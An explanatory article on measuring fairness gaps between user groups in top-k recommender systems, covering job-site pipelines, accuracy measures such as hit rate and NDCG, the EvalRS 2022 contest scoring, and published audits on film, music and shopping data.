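# Fairness in top-k recommendation: measuring gaps between user groups at several cut-offs

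## What a group audit of a top-k recommender compares

A recommender system picks the few items each user will see from a large catalogue, such as a shop's products, a streaming service's films and songs, or a job site's vacancies. It ranks items separately for each user and shows the first k, called the top-k list. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, write that k is 5 to 20 in much of the research because users' attention is limited. Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, gives a range of 1 to 20 and cites screen size as a reason.

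A group audit checks whether a recommender's top-k lists treat different kinds of people alike. The auditor groups people by an attribute, such as gender, age band, country or level of activity, computes the same measure for each group, and compares the results. Every such measure has a cut-off, which is the last rank in the list that it counts. A gap is the difference between two groups on one measure at one cut-off. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the measure, because a site can serve two groups equally on one measure and very unequally on another.

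### From the catalogue to the screen

*Learning to Retrieve for Job Matching* (Shen, Juan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the professional network LinkedIn produces a list of jobs for each job seeker. The site has tens of millions of job listings and more than 65 million job seekers a week, so carefully scoring every listing for every seeker would take far too much computation. Instead, a fast retrieval step uses the member's profile to select a small set of plausible vacancies, called candidates. A slower model then scores and sorts them.

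*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) reports that retrieval in LinkedIn's search engine, a close relative of its recommender, keeps 1,000 items from a collection of up to 1.3 billion. A heavier model re-ranks the top 250, and business rules then adjust the order. Shen and colleagues describe a similar last step for recommendations, in which the site merges ordinary listings with promoted ones, for which employers pay by the click, and another model balances the mix. The first k vacancies then appear on the screen.

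A suitable vacancy can drop out at any stage of this path. Retrieval may miss it, the ranking model may put it thirtieth, or a paid listing may push it from tenth place to eleventh. An audit of the top-k list can't distinguish these failures, because the vacancy is missing from the list in every case. The audit can therefore show that a gap between user groups exists, but not which stage caused it.

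### What counts as relevant

A relevant item, such as a suitable vacancy, is one the auditor believes the user wants, usually because of a recorded click, purchase, play or application. Job sites hold several such records, which conflict. Shen and colleagues distinguish being qualified for a job from engaging with it, by which they mean applying. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025), also about LinkedIn, treats an application as a positive example and a skipped or dismissed listing as a negative one. At the French public employment service, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, trained some models on applications and others on hires. They argue that a vacancy's value to a job seeker depends on both how much the person would like the job and how likely an application is to succeed.

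Some sites judge relevance by a written policy instead of by user behaviour. *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search* (Behdin, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that grades how well a job matches a search, on a five-point scale defined by LinkedIn's product policy. A "relevant" job is then a good match under the policy, but the person searching might not have chosen it.

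The choice of what counts as relevant can decide the outcome of a group audit. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that clicks and applications mix together what people saw, what they liked, what they were qualified for and how the page was laid out. In *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, Burke (2017) gives a hypothetical case in which men click more optimistically on high-paying jobs. An auditor who equated clicks with relevance would then mark more well-paid vacancies as relevant to men than to equally qualified women, and a recommender that reproduced the pattern would look accurate for both groups.

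### Offline tests and live experiments

Most audits outside companies are offline tests, which use only recorded behaviour. The tester hides part of each user's history (the held-out interactions), trains the recommender on the rest, and checks whether the hidden items appear near the top of its ranking.

Bied and colleagues test their model on people who found work in a given week. The held-out item is the vacancy that led to the hire, and they measure how often the model ranks it among the top k vacancies available that week, with k usually at 10, 20, 50 or 100. If a woman took a job as a laboratory technician and the model had ranked that vacancy fourteenth for her, her case counts as a failure at k = 10 and a success at k = 20.

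The tester also has to decide which interactions to hide. *Yambda-5B* (2025), which introduces a large public dataset, describes two common schemes. In leave-one-out testing, the tester hides each user's last positive interaction. Because these interactions fall on different dates, the model may train on events that happened after the ones it has to predict. The other scheme uses a single cut-off date for all users, which removes that problem, but some users in the test period may have no earlier history. If one group joined the site more recently than another, the choice of scheme would change which of its members the audit covers and how much of their history the model has.

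A deeper weakness is that the records show only what people did with the items they came across. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) stress in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* that a missing click does not imply dislike. Yet offline tests usually count an item without a record as irrelevant, and Rampisela notes that this makes recommenders look worse than they are. The error can be larger for some groups than for others. If an earlier version of the site seldom showed engineering jobs to women, the logs will contain few applications by women for those jobs, and the test will count few of a new recommender's engineering suggestions to women as relevant. There is no standard fix. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) compared several offline designs with much denser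 feedback from users and concluded that no single design is best everywhere.

A live experiment, or A/B test, avoids part of this problem by observing people as they respond to new lists. The site divides its users at random, gives each part a different version of the recommender, and compares what they do. In the test that *PAIR* (2026) describes, LinkedIn changed the retrieval step for one part of its users and kept the old one for the other. Both parts had the same ranking model, so the comparison isolated the effect of retrieval on clicks. Such tests are expensive. According to *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), they can require millions of users and take weeks, so companies discard most ideas offline and run live tests on the few that survive. Outsiders seldom have access to a live site at all. (Researchers also run user studies, in which recruited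 participants try out a system under controlled conditions, but these are usually small.)

A group audit can use an A/B test to establish that a new ranking model raised women's clicks by more than men's, because the site assigns versions of the software at random. Gender and age are not randomly assigned, so explaining why women and men click at different rates under the same model requires further evidence.

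### Accuracy, share and response

Writers on fairness often run together three comparisons that call for different data.

| What the auditor compares | Main measures | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: whether each user group gets items that suit it | Hit rate, miss rate, NDCG | The lists and evidence of relevance, such as held-out interactions |
| Share and exposure: what or who fills the places | Skew, exposure | The lists, a group label for each item or person listed and, for skew, a target share |
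| Response: whether users click on what they see | Click-through rate | A log of impressions and clicks from a live site |

Hit rate (HR@k) is the share of users with at least one relevant item in their top k. Miss rate is the share of test cases in which the relevant item is missing from the top k, so lower is better. NDCG@k is a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit when relevant items rank higher.

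Skew@k compares a group's share of the top k with a target share, the proportion the auditor decides the group should have. Exposure is the attention an item can expect at its rank, so first place counts for more than tenth. An auditor can compute a plain share without knowing what users wanted, so shares are easy to obtain but don't measure whether the lists were good.

Click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions, where an impression is one showing of one item to one user. It depends on the quality of the list, but also on the user's habits and on position bias, the tendency of higher-placed items to get more clicks because more people look at them.

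Groups can be equal on one comparison and differ widely on another. If 40% of women and 40% of men on a job site find a relevant vacancy in their top ten, the accuracy gap is zero. But half the vacancies in the men's lists might be management posts, against a fifth in the women's. Rampisela raises the possibility that equally accurate lists can hold different kinds of items for different groups, and so keep a stereotype going. Women on this site might also click more often than men, perhaps because their lists are better or because they compare more vacancies before applying, but the click-through rate alone would not distinguish between these explanations.

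### The people who receive lists and the people in them

Burke distinguished fairness to consumers, who receive recommendations, from fairness to providers, who supply the recommended items. Rampisela calls these user-side and item-side fairness. Sometimes fairness is a concern on only one side. When a bank recommends its own credit cards, every item has the same provider, so the bank could treat only its customers unfairly. On Kiva, a site where members of the public make interest-free loans to small entrepreneurs, the lenders are in effect donors, and Burke's concern is fairness to the partner organisations that seek the loans. In job recommendation, both sides matter because job seekers want good vacancies and employers want good applicants.

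Recruiting sites complicate the audit because they also recommend people. LinkedIn suggests members to recruiters as possible candidates for a job, so the recruiter is the user and the members are the items. A woman looking for work may thus receive a list of vacancies and also appear, or fail to appear, in a recruiter's list of candidates. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, count both among the fairness concerns of job platforms.

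Skew is an item-side measure because it describes who occupies the places in a list. It comes up in discussions of fairness to users because the people listed on a recruiting site are also users of the platform. A skew figure for women in recruiters' lists does not directly measure whether women receive suitable vacancies. The auditor needs hit rate or another accuracy measure for that, computed on the lists that women themselves receive.

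The two sides also differ in whether men and women compete for places on a list. A recruiter's top ten has ten places, so one more woman in it means one fewer man. Each job seeker has a separate list, so improving women's lists need not make men's worse. But Bied and colleagues note that a site may recommend the same vacancy to many people, which can lower each applicant's chance of getting it.

### Equal shares or equal treatment of the relevant

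A gap is a difference between the lists recommended to different user groups. Calling it unfair also requires a moral or legal standard, and Ekstrand and colleagues insist on this distinction. Two such standards recur in the research.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal shares regardless of relevance. For a recruiter's list, Verma, Gao and Shah (2020), in *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation*, state it as a match between each group's proportion in the top k and its proportion in the underlying population. In terms of probability:

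P(in top k | group A) = P(in top k | group B)

Equal opportunity requires equal treatment among those who are relevant:

P(in top k | relevant, group A) = P(in top k | relevant, group B)

Suppose 60 men and 40 women match a recruiter's search, and 30 of the men and 10 of the women are qualified. The page shows 20 people. Under demographic parity, it shows 12 men and 8 women, a fifth of each group. If all 20 are qualified, the page includes 40% of the qualified men and 80% of the qualified women. Under equal opportunity, a page of only qualified people shows 15 men and 5 women. That is half of the qualified people in each group, but a quarter of all the men and an eighth of all the women. To meet both standards, the site would have to give at least four of the women's eight places to unqualified women while leaving out qualified ones.

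Demographic parity ignores real differences in qualification. Equal opportunity relies entirely on the label "relevant", so if past employers overlooked capable women, the count of ten is too low and an audit using this standard will repeat the error.

When each user has exactly one held-out item, a group's hit rate is the probability that a relevant item reaches the top k, so equal opportunity between user groups means equal hit rates.

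### Why jobs raise the stakes

An unequal list of films mostly inconveniences the person who receives it, since no ranking of films suits everyone and a film missed today will usually still be available next week. Unequal job recommendations matter more, because vacancies close and differ in ways that most people would rank alike, above all in salary. Burke suggests that a site concerned with fairness should track the salaries of the jobs it recommends as an outcome in their own right. Vassøy and Langseth warn that a recommender trained on historical data may come to associate one gender with lower wages. When recruiters are shown ranked candidates, Rampisela observes, a lower rank makes a candidate less visible and less likely to be selected, which puts their livelihood at risk.

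Many places also have long-standing laws against discrimination in hiring. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives such laws as one reason to study fairness in recommendation. No comparable laws cover differences in how well a service predicts users' taste in films.

The contrast is weaker on the item side, where a musician's income may depend on a streaming service's lists much as an applicant's prospects depend on a recruiter's. Personal preference also matters when the items are jobs. Burke points out that some people would accept lower pay for flexible hours or a shorter commute, so an auditor must explain a difference in average salary between two groups' lists before calling it discrimination.

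## Hit rate and other accuracy measures, computed per group

Accuracy measures score a user's top-k list by the relevant items in it. Let R be the number of relevant items a user has, and h the number of them that appear in the top k. Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021), in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, set out the usual measures for a single user, which in this notation are:

- HR@k = 1 if h is at least 1, otherwise 0
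- Recall@k = h / R
- Precision@k = h / k
- Reciprocal rank: RR@k = 1 / (rank of the highest-placed relevant item), or 0 if h = 0
- DCG@k = the sum of 1 / log₂(rank + 1) over the relevant items in the top k
- NDCG@k = DCG@k / (the largest DCG@k that any list could reach for this user)

If a recommender ranks a job seeker's three relevant vacancies 2nd, 7th and 15th, the list at k = 10 contains two of them, so h = 2 and R = 3. The hit rate is 1, recall is 0.67, precision is 0.2 and reciprocal rank is 0.5. DCG is 0.63 + 0.33 = 0.96. The best possible list would have all three vacancies at the top and a DCG of 2.13, so NDCG is 0.45.

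Reciprocal rank and NDCG both reward high placement, but reciprocal rank falls much faster as a relevant item moves down the list. For a user with one relevant item, moving it from first place to second cuts reciprocal rank from 1 to 0.5 and NDCG from 1 to 0.63. In tenth place, reciprocal rank is 0.1 and NDCG is 0.29.

When a test hides exactly one item per user, R = 1 and h is either 0 or 1, so hit rate and recall are equal. Precision is recall divided by k, so reporting all three gives no more information than reporting one.

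### One name for several measures

When users have more than one relevant item, "hit rate" can mean different things. Tamm and colleagues trained one recommender on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and scored its predictions with ten software libraries at a cut-off of 20. Six libraries returned a hit rate of 0.475. A seventh returned 1.15 because it computed the average number of hits per user instead of the share of users with at least one hit. Tamm and colleagues also found papers that define hit rate with the formula for recall, which would give 0.096 on the same lists. In seven of the fifteen papers they checked, a reader could not be sure which versions of the measures the researchers had used.

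Another variant pools the users, dividing the total number of hits by the total number of relevant items. *RevGNN* (2024), which recommends reviewers for academic papers, uses this variant, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Multimodal Recommender Systems* (2023) describes hit rate in much the same way. Pooling gives more weight to users with many relevant items. Suppose nine users have one relevant item each and a tenth has 91, and the recommender finds one relevant item for each user. The ordinary hit rate is 1 and average recall is 0.90, but the pooled figure is 10 / 100 = 0.10.

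A stated definition of hit rate may not match what the code computes. For example, the documentation of FairDiverse, a fairness toolkit, describes hit rate as the share of users with at least one hit, but its code divides the number of hits by the largest number that could fit in k places.

The definitions of hit rate all agree when each user has one held-out item. EvalRS 2022, a public contest for music recommenders, defined hit rate as recall at k = 100 and hid one song per user, so its figures are hit rates under every definition. When users have more than one held-out item, anyone comparing gaps across papers should check each paper's formula and preferably its code.

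### From user scores to a gap

The standard evaluation averages scores over all users. In *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) object that this average treats users as interchangeable. Two recommenders with the same mean NDCG can have very different distributions of NDCG across users, and a change that raises the mean may still leave some users worse off. They want evaluators to report results by subgroup as well as the overall average. A group audit does this by averaging user scores within each group. Some software libraries, such as rmet, include functions for computing the differences between groups.

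Suppose a job site tests its recommender on 1,000 women and 3,000 men, with one held-out vacancy per person. At k = 10, the recommendations include the held-out vacancy for 320 of the women and 1,050 of the men.

| | Users | Hits | HR@10 | Miss rate@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,000 | 320 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Men | 3,000 | 1,050 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Everyone | 4,000 | 1,370 | 0.3425 | 0.6575 |

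The simplest comparison is the difference, here 0.03. Out of every hundred men and every hundred women, the site finds the right vacancy for three more men than women. Vassøy and Langseth list eight papers that compare groups in this way. Some take the absolute difference in recall, precision or NDCG, and others leave the reader to compare the groups in a table or graph. An absolute difference does not show which group is ahead, so an audit should also name that group.

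An auditor can also divide one rate by the other. The women's hit rate is 0.32 / 0.35 = 0.914 times the men's. The relative gap depends on whether the auditor counts hits or misses, while the absolute difference is 0.03 either way. On the same 4,000 test cases, the women's hit rate is 8.6% lower than the men's, and their miss rate is 4.6% higher (0.68 / 0.65 = 1.046).

The argument for a relative figure is that the same difference matters more when accuracy is low. Park, Kim and Kim (2022), in *Item-based Variational Auto-encoder for Fair Music Recommendation*, compare a model whose hit rate is 0.2 with one whose hit rate is 0.02. A group's deviation of 0.01 from the average is 5% of the first model's hit rate but 50% of the second's. They propose dividing the standard deviation of the groups' hit rates by the average hit rate. This is sensible, but when hit rates are tiny, a few extra hits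 in one group can produce an alarming ratio.

EvalRS 2022 measured distance from the overall average instead. Chia, Attanasio and colleagues (2023), in *E Pluribus Unum*, the organisers' retrospective, give the formula for the miss rate equality difference, or MRED:

MRED = −Σ |miss rate of group − overall miss rate|

The sum is over the groups, and the minus sign makes higher scores better, with 0 as the best possible. In the example, the women's miss rate is 0.0225 from the overall rate and the men's is 0.0075, so MRED is −0.03. With two groups that include every user, the overall rate lies between the two group rates, so the distances add up to the gap between them.

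Each group's distance from the overall rate needs careful interpretation because it depends on group size. Men make up three quarters of the users, so the overall rate is closer to theirs, and this alone makes women appear three times as far from it as men.

Published MRED figures may also be on a different scale from the formula. Park and colleagues describe MRED as an average over the groups, and their numbers fit that description. For one of their models, the distances of four song-popularity groups add up to 0.211, and the reported score is −0.0529, a quarter of that total with a minus sign. The averaged version would give the job site −0.015, half the gap. Dividing by the number of groups makes no difference in a contest where everyone uses the same code and groups, but it matters when comparing an MRED with a plain difference from another study.

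None of these forms shows how a gap closed. If a new model lowers the men's hit rate to 0.32 and leaves the women's at 0.32, the difference is 0, the ratio is 1 and MRED is perfect, even though neither group gets better recommendations. One remedy, described by Vassøy and Langseth, is to report each group's change in accuracy from the old model to the new one alongside the gap.

### What each score leaves out

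Hit rate is the same whether the relevant item is first or tenth. Suppose that, on the job site above, the recommender ranks every vacancy it finds for a woman second and every one it finds for a man fifth. Men still have the higher hit rate (0.35 to 0.32), but women have the higher average reciprocal rank (0.16 to 0.07) and average NDCG (0.20 to 0.14). Which group the site serves better depends on whether people read all ten listings or only the first few.

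Hit rate also does not count relevant items beyond the first. One suitable vacancy may be enough for somebody who will take only one job, but a listener who gets eight good songs has a better list than one who gets only one, and both lists count as one hit. Reciprocal rank has the same limitation because it depends only on the highest-placed relevant item. Recall, precision and NDCG count further hits, but their values also depend on how many relevant items a user has.

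If a user has more relevant items (R) than the list has places (k), recall cannot exceed k / R. If a user has fewer, some places must go to items that count as irrelevant, so precision cannot exceed R / k. Vassøy and Langseth note more generally that the fixed list length and the varying number of correct items per user heavily influence rates of this kind.

These limits matter for a group audit because groups often differ in how much history they have. For example, if a music service's younger users have each played 100 songs and its older users 20, hiding a fifth of each history for testing leaves 20 relevant songs for a younger user and 4 for an older one. The table gives the expected scores at k = 10 for two recommenders. The first is ideal and fills each list with as many relevant songs as possible. The second is mediocre but treats both groups alike: every relevant song for either group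 has a 10% chance of reaching the top ten and is equally likely to land in any of the ten places.

| Measure at k = 10 | Ideal: older (R = 4) | Ideal: younger (R = 20) | Even-handed: older (R = 4) | Even-handed: younger (R = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.4 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| NDCG | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The ideal recommender makes no mistakes, yet its recall is 0.5 lower for younger users and its precision is 0.6 lower for older users. Its hit rate and NDCG are the same for both groups, as they should be. The even-handed recommender has equal recall for both groups but unequal hit rates. A younger user has twenty relevant items that could produce a hit and an older user has four, and this difference alone makes the hit rate 0.54 higher for younger users.

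Dividing the hits by R or k, whichever is smaller, partly repairs recall, because a perfect list then always scores 1. Tamm and colleagues report that one well-known recommendation paper does this. The change removes the gap under the ideal recommender but creates one under the even-handed recommender, where recall becomes 0.10 for older users and 0.20 for younger ones. No measure in the table is equal across the two groups in both cases, so the auditor has to decide what equal service means before choosing one. Hit rate suits an auditor who thinks each user is owed one good item, while ordinary recall suits one who thinks each relevant item should have the same chance of being recommended, whoever wants it.

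An auditor can also hold R constant, either by comparing younger and older users who have the same number of relevant items or by hiding just one item per user. With one hidden item, the limits are the same for everybody (precision at k = 10 cannot exceed 0.1), so differences in R can no longer produce a gap. The recommender still has far more training data about a user with 99 known songs than about one with 19, but any resulting gap is a real difference in how well the system predicts for the two groups, which an audit should find.

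### Group tests in a public contest: EvalRS

Recommendation contests usually rank entries by overall accuracy. The organisers of EvalRS 2022 wanted to change that, and in *A challenge for rounded evaluation of recommender systems*, Tagliabue, Bianchi and Schnabel (2023) argue that accuracy should not be the only goal. Giobergia (2022), who entered the contest, explains in *Triplet Losses-based Matrix Factorization for Robust Recommendations* that recommenders tend to learn the preferences of the majority, and that a single overall score such as hit rate does not show when other users are served less well. Chia and colleagues add that systems built only for accuracy can transfer badly from the test data to real use.

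More than 150 people in 50 teams took part. They worked with data from the music site Last.fm, covering about 38 million listening events by 119,555 users across 820,998 tracks. The test hid one random song from each user's history, and a system could recommend 100 songs per user.

The organisers divided the test cases in five ways, then computed a miss rate for each group and, from those, an MRED for each division. Three of the divisions group cases by the user's gender, country or amount of past listening. The other two group them by the popularity of the hidden track or of its artist. A test case from a user who mostly plays hits therefore falls into the least popular track group if the hidden song is obscure.

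Park and colleagues tried two versions of the same neural network, one that learns from each user's list of songs and one that learns from each song's list of listeners. Their overall miss rates were fairly close, at 0.84 and 0.79, but the gap between popularity groups was much larger for the user-based version. It missed 94% of hidden songs in the least-played group and 64% in the most-played, while the song-based version missed 89% and 88%.

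The final score combined the five MREDs with hit rate, average reciprocal rank and two tests of other qualities, such as whether a wrong recommendation resembled the right song. In the first phase, the organisers took a plain average of the nine. In the second, they rescaled each result by where it fell between their own baseline system and the best first-phase entry, then took a weighted average meant to favour the fairness tests and the tests of other qualities slightly.

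Chia and colleagues later analysed the scoring and estimated that it had given the MRED for listening activity about 14 times the weight of hit rate, much more than they had intended. In the leaderboard of ten systems that Giobergia reproduces, the organisers' baseline has the highest hit rate, 0.036, but the lowest overall score. The system in first place has a hit rate of 0.015.

A system can improve its MRED score by becoming less accurate. A recommender that misses every hidden song has a miss rate of 1 in every group and therefore a perfect MRED of 0. The organisers had foreseen this and set a minimum hit rate, but many teams then submitted systems just above it.

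The entry by Park and colleagues, which the organisers chose as the best solution, shows that such scoring can reward lower accuracy. Their song-based network had a hit rate of 0.21 in the first phase. Their final version, which reserved a set number of places for each band of artist popularity, had a hit rate of 0.016. Compared with the baseline, it cut the average gap between countries' miss rates and the overall rate from 0.0090 to 0.0037. As a share of each system's own hit rate, however, the gap fell only from 25% to 23%, so most of the apparent gain for countries came from the fall in accuracy. The gain for gender looks larger, with the gap falling from 17% of the hit rate to 4%, but it is uncertain because the absolute gap ranged from 0.0003 to 0.0012 across the four rounds of testing.

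Chia and colleagues have since proposed a different way to combine the scores. They use the submissions to estimate how much hit rate a good system gives up for a given improvement in each other measure, convert every score into units of hit rate, and then apply weights. The organisers still have to decide how much fairness is worth, but the weights they choose are closer to the ones entrants face in practice. *EvalRS 2023. Well-Rounded Recommender Systems For Real-World Deployments* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2023) describes plans for an open-ended hackathon at the 2023 edition, using an enlarged version of the music data and offering prizes for contributions such as new measures and analyses of models.

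## What audits of recommendation accuracy have found

Few public datasets record both people's choices and their demographics, so accuracy audits mostly use film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from Last.fm. On both datasets, recommenders are measurably more accurate for some groups of users than for others, but the audits differ on which groups get the better recommendations. The largest reported gaps are between active and inactive users, and these may be due in large part to how the tests count relevant items.

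### Films and music

In 2015, Markus Schedl and colleagues found that the precision and recall of simple music recommenders differed substantially by users' gender, age and country (described in Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues, 2021, *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain*). A 2017 short paper, *The demographics of cool popularity and recommender performance for different groups*, reported that several algorithms were more accurate for dominant demographic groups. That fitted the obvious guess that a recommender learns most about the groups that supply most of its data.

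Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, tested collaborative filtering, which recommends items from patterns in many users' behaviour, on MovieLens and Last.fm data. They found differences in NDCG@10 between demographic groups on both datasets, but the larger group was only sometimes the better served, which weakens the guess that recommenders favour larger groups. They also warned that popularity complicates the comparison. Widely consumed items are the most likely to be among those held out for testing, so a recommender scores higher offline by suggesting them, and users who like them appear well served.

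Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, reran the audit on MovieLens 1M and Last.fm 360K. They used matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and predicts that a user will like an item when their lists match. They tested differences between user groups with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all users by their scores and checks whether some groups rank higher than expected by chance.

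The 2018 audit found significant gender differences on both datasets, and the rerun by Neophytou and colleagues also found a gender gap, with women getting less accurate recommendations than men. The 2018 audit found a significant effect of age on only one of its datasets, while the rerun found that accuracy fell steadily as users got older. However, the rerun generated 1,000 recommendations per user, 100 times as many as a top-ten list, so the two results cover different stretches of the list. The rerun also found that users from countries with more people in the data got better recommendations.

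In the rerun, how much a person had used the service and how popular their choices were both strongly predicted accuracy, and both varied significantly between demographic groups. A gender gap can therefore arise even if the recommender treats equally active men and women alike. Suppose it finds the right item for 40% of heavy users and 20% of light users, whatever their gender. If 70% of men and 40% of women are heavy users, the hit rate is 34% for men and 28% for women. Women are still worse served, but the remedy would be to improve the lists for light users.

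Melchiorre and colleagues built a much larger dataset from Last.fm, with over two billion listening records from more than 120,000 users between 2005 and 2020, and prepared a subset for studying gender, age and country. They trained a range of collaborative filtering algorithms and again found significant differences in recall and NDCG between men and women. When they repeated women's records in the training data until there were as many as men's, the gaps shrank only slightly.

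### Active and inactive shoppers

The largest accuracy gaps in this literature come from a study that grouped users by activity rather than demographics. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, used Amazon purchases of beauty, grocery and health products. They called the most active 5% of users "advantaged" and everyone else "disadvantaged", and measured activity in three ways: by number of purchases, total spending, and the highest price paid for one item.

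They tested four recommenders, two of them neural networks. The measures were NDCG@10 and F1@10, where F1 combines precision and recall:

F1@k = 2 × precision@k × recall@k / (precision@k + recall@k)

When users were grouped by number of purchases, the NDCG gap between groups ranged from 0.18 to 0.32 across the twelve combinations of recommender and category. The gap ranged from 0.20 to 0.31 when they were grouped by total spending, and from 0.09 to 0.14 when they were grouped by highest price. The results tables include no significance tests.

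Li and colleagues then re-ranked the lists. Their method starts from a longer list for each user, with items scored by predicted preference. It picks ten items per user to get the highest total score while keeping the F1 gap under a chosen limit. The table shows the results for NeuMF, one of the neural networks, on the grocery data.

| | Most active 5% | Other users | Gap | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
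| NDCG@10 before | 0.683 | 0.361 | 0.322 | 0.389 |
| NDCG@10 after | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| F1@10 before | 0.360 | 0.125 | 0.235 | 0.145 |
| F1@10 after | 0.208 | 0.150 | 0.058 | 0.155 |

The gap narrowed mostly because the active users' lists got worse. Active users lost 0.18 NDCG on average, while the other users gained 0.03. The overall average still rose because the other users far outnumbered the active ones.

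These figures are hard to take at face value because the design of the test accounts for some of the high scores. Each recommender had to pick out a user's held-out purchases when they were mixed with 100 random items the user had never bought, which is much easier than ranking the whole catalogue of 8,713 grocery items.

The other feature is the number of held-out purchases per user, which directly affects the gap. Li and colleagues held out about a tenth of the purchases for the final test. In the grocery data, the most active 5% of users have at least twenty purchases in training, so they would have around three in the test. Nearly four fifths of users have fewer than ten in training and would have about one in the test. A perfect top ten for someone with one held-out purchase has a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. With three held-out purchases, the F1 is 0.46. A perfect recommender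 would therefore show an F1 gap of about 0.28, more than the 0.235 that NeuMF produced. NDCG corrects for this ceiling but can still be higher for users with more held-out items, so some of the NDCG gap may be an artefact as well.

Rahmani, Dehghan and colleagues (2022), in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, also found that the original re-ranking method requires information about which items are relevant that no live site has. When they estimated relevance from the training data instead, the method still worked on average, shrinking the gap by 42% and raising overall NDCG by 4% across eight datasets and six recommenders.

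They also defined advantaged users in two ways, as the most active 5% and as the 20% who had consumed the largest number of popular items. On Epinions, a product review site, advantaged users got more accurate recommendations from all six recommenders under both definitions. On Last.fm, whether there was much of a gap depended on the definition.

| Recommender (Last.fm, top 10) | NDCG gap, grouped by activity | NDCG gap, grouped by popular items |
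|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| BPR (learns from pairs of items) | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| Poisson factorisation | −0.012 | 0.014 |
| Weighted matrix factorisation | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| NeuMF | −0.002 | 0.033 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.010 | 0.031 |

A minus sign means the supposedly disadvantaged users got better recommendations. Overall NDCG on this dataset lies between 0.03 and 0.06, so a gap of 0.03 is large.

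Activity fails to separate Last.fm users, probably because the most active 5% have hardly more relevant items than everyone else. Rahmani and colleagues report 27 such items each for the most active users and 24 for the rest, compared with about 91 and 24 on Epinions. They suggest that the cause is Last.fm users' relatively high average number of interactions, but this can't fully explain the result because Epinions has a higher average and a clear gap. Grouping by popular items does separate Last.fm users, with 33 items each against 22. This grouping counts popular items instead of taking their share of a user's history, so it partly measures activity too.

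### Gender and age under one protocol

By 2022 researchers had proposed many methods for closing gaps, but most had been tested only in ways their inventors chose. In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) collected fifteen of these methods and got eight running, four of which apply to top-k lists. They tested these four on ten recommenders, using the same data, the same split into training and test sets, and the same accuracy measure, NDCG, though they do not state its cut-off. They checked each gap for significance with a Mann–Whitney test, the two-group counterpart of Kruskal–Wallis.

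One audit used MovieLens 1M, with 6,040 users, and Last.fm 1K, which had 268 users left after those with missing or implausible details were removed. For each user attribute, it formed two groups and subtracted the smaller group's NDCG from the larger group's.

Before any correction, all ten recommenders gave men, the larger gender group on MovieLens, significantly better recommendations. The larger age group also got better recommendations from all ten, and nine of these gaps were significant. On Last.fm, all ten gave the gender minority better recommendations, significantly so in seven cases. Most of the age gaps on Last.fm also favoured the minority, but only two were significant, which is unsurprising with so few users.

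The next table gives some of the gender results before and after mitigation. A minus sign means that the minority is ahead.

| Recommender | Method for closing the gap | MovieLens 1M | Last.fm 1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (UserKNN) | Balance the training data | 0.031 → 0.024 | −0.110 → −0.106 |
| Most popular items | Balance the training data | 0.035 → 0.030 | −0.085 → −0.102 |
| Matrix factorisation (PMF) | Re-rank, as in Li and colleagues | 0.020 → 0.015 | −0.069 → −0.049 |
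| Co-clustering (LBM) | Make clusters independent of gender | 0.006 → 0.004 | −0.035 → −0.058 |
| SLIM-U | Give each user equal numbers of male and female neighbours | 0.022 → 0.028 | −0.128 → 0.072 |

Most corrections barely changed the gap on MovieLens, but SLIM-U's widened it. On Last.fm, SLIM-U's correction overshot, turning a large advantage for the minority into a smaller one for the majority, while overall NDCG fell from 0.348 to 0.301. The gap between age groups on Last.fm grew in all ten cases. It grew most for SLIM-U, from 0.065 to 0.145, while overall NDCG fell from 0.348 to 0.207. The other increases were small, and with 268 users some are probably noise. These results from Boratto and colleagues are still good reason to distrust a method that has worked on one dataset with one kind of group.

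### Newer recommenders

*Aligning Performance with Contribution* (Zhang, Fang and Sun, 2027) proposes a new idea of fairness, but its results for unmodified recommenders also bear on Li and colleagues' finding. Zhang and colleagues tested three neural recommenders on two MovieLens datasets and on Amazon office supplies. They scored each user's contribution to training, partly by number of interactions, grouped users by that score, and checked whether groups that contributed more also had higher NDCG. For the unmodified recommenders, they measured NDCG at a cut-off of 10.

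Their measure is a rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They call it UGF, a name Li and colleagues also use for a plain difference in accuracy. Converted back to the usual scale, where 1 means accuracy rises with contribution at every step and 0 means no relation, the averages run from −0.31 to 0.47. The correlation was positive for all three recommenders on MovieLens 1M, but five of the six correlations on the other two datasets were negative.

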